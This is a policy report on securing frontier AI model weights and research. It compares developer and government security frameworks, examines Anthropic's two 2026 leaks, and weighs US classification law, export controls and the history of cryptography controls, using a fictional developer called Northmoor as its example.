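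| Anthropic | Mainly model weights | AI Safety Levels | Model's capabilities | Outside reviewers of Risk Reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 version | Models past a threshold | High or Critical | Model's capabilities | Audits that the company arranges |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Mainly model weights | RAND's security levels | Model's capabilities | None with power to enforce |
| EU Code | Unreleased weights | Covered or exempt | Systemic risk, unless a public model is more capable | European Commission |
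| SB 53 | Unreleased weights | None | Training compute and company revenue | State attorney general |
| NIST | Weights, data, configuration settings | None yet | None yet | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Weights, "sensitive information" | Labels without levels | None | None, though it encourages audits |

Only the SL5 draft lists research as a separate asset, and it doesn't grade that research. RAND's proposed levels for algorithmic insights are more detailed, but no developer seems to have said publicly that it uses them.

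Capability is the most common trigger for stronger protection, but it can come too late for a training recipe, which could be worth stealing long before the model it produces crosses a threshold. By the time testers establish that the model is dangerous, the recipe might be months old and many employees may have read it.

### How much can outsiders check?

Most of the evidence for what developers do comes from the developers themselves, and Anthropic's roadmap is an example. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme, who are paid to find them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

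Anthropic published the goal, the deadline and the test in advance, which is better than making a vague promise. But it also chose the goal, ran the test and judged the result itself. The goal concerned misuse by customers, so the result is not evidence about the security of the weights.

Outside review could help. Anthropic said that its reviewers would know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest, although thezvi quotes the company as committing only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review. The policy also allows redactions, which is reasonable because a full description of the defences would help an attacker. But this means outsiders learn least about the company's defences, which it has the most reason to judge too favourably.

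Independent experts are less positive than the companies. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier developers doesn't reach SL5, and predicts that AI will automate its own research before developers reach that level. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Both judgements are plausible, because the developers don't claim SL5. But neither the task force nor Nevo published a test of a particular company, and both were arguing for more work on SL5.

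Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what mattered most for *AI Security Priorities*. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, which suggests the participants found existing audits inadequate. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, but it is still a reason to give the ranking of audits slightly less weight. None of the ten priorities ranked most important involved identifying or labelling sensitive assets. The participants may have thought companies already know which assets are sensitive, or that other problems are harder.

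### Two leaks at Anthropic

Accidents provide a different kind of evidence, because the company doesn't choose when they happen. In March 2026 Anthropic exposed internal material twice within a week. First, it left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, where anyone could find them, because its website's publishing system made uploaded files public by default. A few days later, it released a version of its programming tool, Claude Code, with a debugging file from which readers could reconstruct about half a million lines of the tool's source code. Anthropic confirmed both incidents, blamed human error, and said the second had exposed no customer data or credentials.

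A label on the draft announcement probably wouldn't have prevented the leak, because the publishing system could make a file public without one. If the system had treated every new file as internal by default, an employee who forgot the setting would have caused a delay instead of a leak. The same rule would have overprotected thousands of Northmoor's code changes, but it adds little work on a publishing system, where somebody has to approve each file for release anyway.

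The second leak is closer to the problem of derived artefacts, because the debugging file was a by-product of the source code. Software could have automatically given the file the source code's label, and a check on the finished package would then have found an internal file and stopped the public release. The check would have needed an exception for the program itself, which also comes from internal code but which Anthropic meant to publish.

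Neither leak included model weights, so neither tested the protections that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes. A company could comply fully with such a policy and still publish its source code by mistake.

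## Can governments classify what AI developers hold, and should they?

When Anthropic accidentally exposed half a million lines of its own source code, it broke no secrecy law, because the code was private property and no official had marked it secret. The United States has several laws that can keep private work secret, but Congress and past presidents designed them for things other than AI models.

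### What American law reaches

Obama's 2009 order lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. Suppose Northmoor, the fictional developer, trains a model with its investors' money. The government doesn't own the weights, and it didn't produce them or have them produced. It doesn't control them either, because the order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and no agency originated the weights. Officials therefore can't classify them, however dangerous the model is.

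A president could sign a new order without the ownership condition, but it would probably achieve less than it seems to, because the classification system relies on government staff and contractors who sign agreements in return for access. Northmoor's engineers have signed no such agreement. Compelling them to keep the information secret would probably take an act of Congress, and the *Progressive* case left open whether Congress has that power.

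A government contract can allow officials to classify some of an AI developer's work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho of the Congressional Research Service. Paying to use a finished model doesn't give the government control of its weights. But if the Air Force paid Northmoor to fine-tune its model on Secret intelligence reports, the new version would be information produced for the government, and officials could classify it. The original weights would stay unclassified on Northmoor's own network, and a thief who wanted the model's general abilities could steal those instead.

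If the government paid for the whole training run, all the weights would fall under the order. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The commission proposed long-term contracts with AI companies, so the government could have classified the results without changing the law.

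Officials can already classify what they learn about a private model. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", whereas the SL5 draft lets the developer set the threshold for its covered models. Under the order, the government could keep its assessment of a model secret while the model was on sale to the public.

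The Atomic Energy Act avoids the ownership problem, because nuclear weapons data are secret no matter who produces them. But the act covers only data about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, so it wouldn't cover a model that finds security holes in software. If a model worked out a new bomb design, the design might fall under the act, but it's much less clear that the model's weights would. To cover AI, Congress would have to pass a new law and define a much broader subject than atomic bombs.

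The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. This applies even if the government had no part in the work. Each order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and go to prison. Northmoor can avoid such orders by keeping its training recipe a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

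| Legal tool | What it covers | Can it reach weights that Northmoor paid for? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13526 | Information the government owns, had produced or controls | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | Data on nuclear weapons, materials and energy | No |
| Invention secrecy order | Inventions in patent applications | Only if Northmoor put them in an application |
| Export controls | Technology that goes abroad or to foreign nationals | Yes, by limiting who may receive them |

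### Export controls on weights

The United States first tried to control the export of weights directly in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a rule covering certain advanced models with unpublished weights. It applied to those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Companies needed a licence to send the weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS would normally refuse a licence, except for exports to a list of allies that included Australia, Canada and France.

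The rule mainly governed where a company could send its weights. It had less to do with how well the company guarded them at home, and a licence requirement doesn't prevent theft.

Commerce announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with parts of it. BIS officials had instructions not to enforce it, and the agency planned a formal notice and a replacement, according to Thompson Hine (2025). The announcement was only a press release, which left companies to judge for themselves how much risk to take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the press release counted as a rule. No replacement control on weights seems to have followed.

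On 12 June 2026 Commerce used a different power to restrict two models Anthropic had just released, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could receive either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security notes that Commerce has sent such private letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips to China. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June.

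The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. A customer who sends Fable a question gets only an answer, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this isn't a release of technology, partly because BIS decided in 2016 that potential access isn't enough. It accepts that employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive the technology. The government's claim was therefore stronger for access to the weights than for ordinary customers' use. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A company sued on 23 June, and no court seems to have settled the question.

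Export controls are a poor substitute for classification because they restrict access by nationality. If Northmoor received such a letter, it would have to keep many of its foreign engineers away from the weights, but any American employee could still open them.

### The case for classification and clearances

Supporters of state secrecy argue that companies can't match the intelligence agencies trying to steal from them. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, a security level that RAND didn't design to stop state-sponsored teams. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people and Reuters couldn't verify its report, but neither company had claimed it could stop the most capable states.

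Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the broadest case for government involvement in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that protecting the most advanced AI from hostile states would require government help, including security clearances, extreme vetting and strict compartments. He also predicted that the government would eventually run the work, with the core researchers in a secure facility.

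The government does have advantages that companies lack. It can check staff against police and intelligence files, and its spies may warn it of a planned theft. It can also threaten leakers with longer sentences. Jack Teixeira received 15 years in prison, while Linwei Ding received less than one. The cases differ in other ways, but the longer sentence might deter an engineer considering a theft.

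But the government's own record is mixed. Its vetting approved both Teixeira and Edward Snowden. The government also failed to protect the files its vetting produces when intruders stole millions of background investigations from the Office of Personnel Management in 2015.

Agencies can also vet engineers and share intelligence about attacks with companies without classifying the weights, which can remain private property. Classification would add compulsion, heavier criminal penalties and secrecy from the public. The argument that companies are outmatched therefore supports government help more strongly than it supports classification.

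### The case against

Officials who run the classification system admit that it covers too much, and extending it to AI development would make the problem worse. Few of the files from Northmoor's training run deserved the top label, but an official who feared blame for a leak would be tempted to classify the whole run. Everyone who worked on it would then need a clearance.

Clearances would also exclude many researchers, because the US government normally gives them only to citizens. Suppose 200 of Northmoor's 600 researchers are foreign citizens, and half of those are permanent residents of the United States. An export control letter like Anthropic's would affect the 100 without permanent residence, but a clearance rule would affect all 200. If research slowed in proportion, the yearly gain from better techniques would fall from 3 times to about 2.1 times. The loss might be smaller if Northmoor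 moved some of these researchers to unclassified work, or larger if the best of them joined a foreign rival.

Classification would also hinder safety research. If a Northmoor researcher found a way past her model's safeguards that also worked on competitors' models, she would normally want to warn them. If an official had classified the finding, she could tell only people with a clearance and a need to know. Obama's order opens by linking progress to the free flow of information, and it bars classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. That limit might not help her, because officials decide which research is clearly related.

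Most of the recent criticism concerns the June export order, but much of it would apply to classification. R Street Institute, a think tank, quoted a security researcher who said the order hurt defenders because the requests that caused alarm were ones defenders would normally make. Lawfare described how, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that anyone could download and marketed it as free of borders. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that similar capabilities were already appearing elsewhere. In a simulated attack by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Classifying one company's model protects little if several companies can build the same thing.

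Secrecy would also concentrate power in officials' hands. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power to treat frontier AI as a national security asset but no coherent law on when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how officials might use that power. In February 2026 the defence secretary designated the company a risk to the military supply chain, after Anthropic asked for exceptions covering fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Harris and Cho report that a federal judge permanently blocked one designation in August for violating the company's constitutional rights, but an appeals court upheld another in September.

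If Northmoor's staff needed clearances, officials could stop its work by withdrawing them. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, judges have been very reluctant to review such withdrawals, so Northmoor would have less protection than Anthropic had.

Defenders of state control can reply that AI companies are already powerful and that voters can't remove their executives, whereas congressional committees can at least question officials about secret programmes. This is a good argument for public oversight of AI companies, but classification would hide the companies' work from most of the people who might provide that oversight.

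### Help without classification

Some people who think AI companies need the government's help with security still don't want it to classify their work. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that private companies can't counter state attackers alone. It proposes classified briefings on threats, voluntary security guidance, and a lead agency to offer tailored help. The guidance would be modeled on the government's biosafety manual, which recommends how laboratories should handle dangerous organisms.

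President Trump adopted part of this approach in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), which gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. Under these partnerships, agencies may vet staff, share intelligence on threats, join in mock attacks, protect data centres and do security research that companies can't do alone. The partnerships specifically include protection against malicious distillation, but they don't involve classifying a company's weights.

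Congress could also require protection without classification, as it has for nuclear power. Under the Atomic Energy Act, companies that run nuclear plants must protect details of their security arrangements as "Safeguards Information". The information is unclassified, but staff can see it only if they have passed a background check and need it for their work. A similar category for AI could cover weights that a company developed with its own money, which the executive order can't do.

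In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of regulation for RAND. They examined seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare, interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed published work.

Mitch and colleagues found that successful regimes needed four things: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, checks on whether companies met them, and penalties for those that didn't. Regimes that were weak in any of these had less compliance and more security gaps. They also recommended matching the requirements to each company's risk and consulting the companies.

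They then compared four approaches to AI security.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

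The first approach would need a new law. Developers of high-risk models would register them and submit security plans, and government testers would try to break in. Regulators could suspend a company's operations if it failed to comply. Mitch and colleagues thought this approach had the greatest potential of the four to stop state attackers. Under the second approach, a developer that neglected security would lose only its federal customers, which might not matter much to a company with far larger private sales.

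The ratings are judgements about regimes that don't yet exist, so they are more useful for comparing options than for predicting results. Mitch and colleagues say the choice of approach should depend mainly on how dangerous decision-makers think AI could become. The partnerships in Trump's memorandum match the fourth approach, which has the lowest ratings for security and compliance.

Even strict regulation can lapse. In July 2023 Congress let the law behind the main federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants expire, and inspectors lost their power to enforce the programme's rules.

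### The attempt to control cryptography

The US government has tried before to keep private research secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Until then, the NSA had faced little competition in cryptography, the science of codes. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to the IEEE, an engineering society, warning that researchers who discussed such work at conferences might break arms export rules. Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October, on the advice of lawyers.

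In 1978 the patent office issued secrecy orders to a computer scientist in Wisconsin and to the inventors of a voice scrambler in Seattle. Officials withdrew both orders within months, after protests. The same year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, and some did.

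The government had more success in controlling products. In the 1990s it generally limited exported software to encryption keys of 40 bits, which are short enough for a computer to guess by trying every possibility. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was protected speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court could decide. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using weak keys left over from the export rules.

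Classification didn't prevent rediscovery either. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method in 1973 that three researchers at MIT found independently and published in 1977. GCHQ kept his work secret until 1997.

The controls slowed the spread of strong encryption for years but never stopped the research. Intelligence agencies may have gained a good deal from the delay, though outsiders can't check because the evidence is secret.

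Algorithmic insights closely resemble cryptography because they can be short and other people can discover them. Model weights are different. Hellman wanted to publish, but most frontier developers want to keep their best weights secret, so a law requiring secrecy would raise fewer free speech objections. Only a few companies can produce such weights, and the files are large. Strong encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, while stolen weights could be more useful to attackers.

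In December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had told the government immediately. The companies were consulting officials about what to publish and when, according to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026).

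This is close to the voluntary review proposed in 1981, and the companies seem to have accepted it without a legal order. But two competitors found weaknesses within months of each other, so others may well find them too. Secrecy might give website operators some time to change their encryption, but probably not much. Both companies plan to move their own systems to new methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

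### What governments had done by late 2026

No government appears to have announced that it has classified weights a company developed with its own money. The United States relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this section authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce sent Anthropic the export letter. CEPA, a think tank, pointed out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

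The voluntary system was also hard for outsiders to examine. According to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and open-weight models from American companies were reportedly exempt. Exempting them makes sense for preventing theft, but not for finding out what a model can do before everyone has it. The framework was still unpublished in October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, had reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials thus gained much of the control that critics of classification had feared, without classifying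 the models.

The reviews also give the government new information to protect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order requires protection against hackers and disloyal staff, but doesn't specify whether agencies receive a model's weights or only use the model on the developer's machines. If they receive the weights, Northmoor would need to add that copy to its map of crown jewels, even though it sits on a network Northmoor doesn't control.
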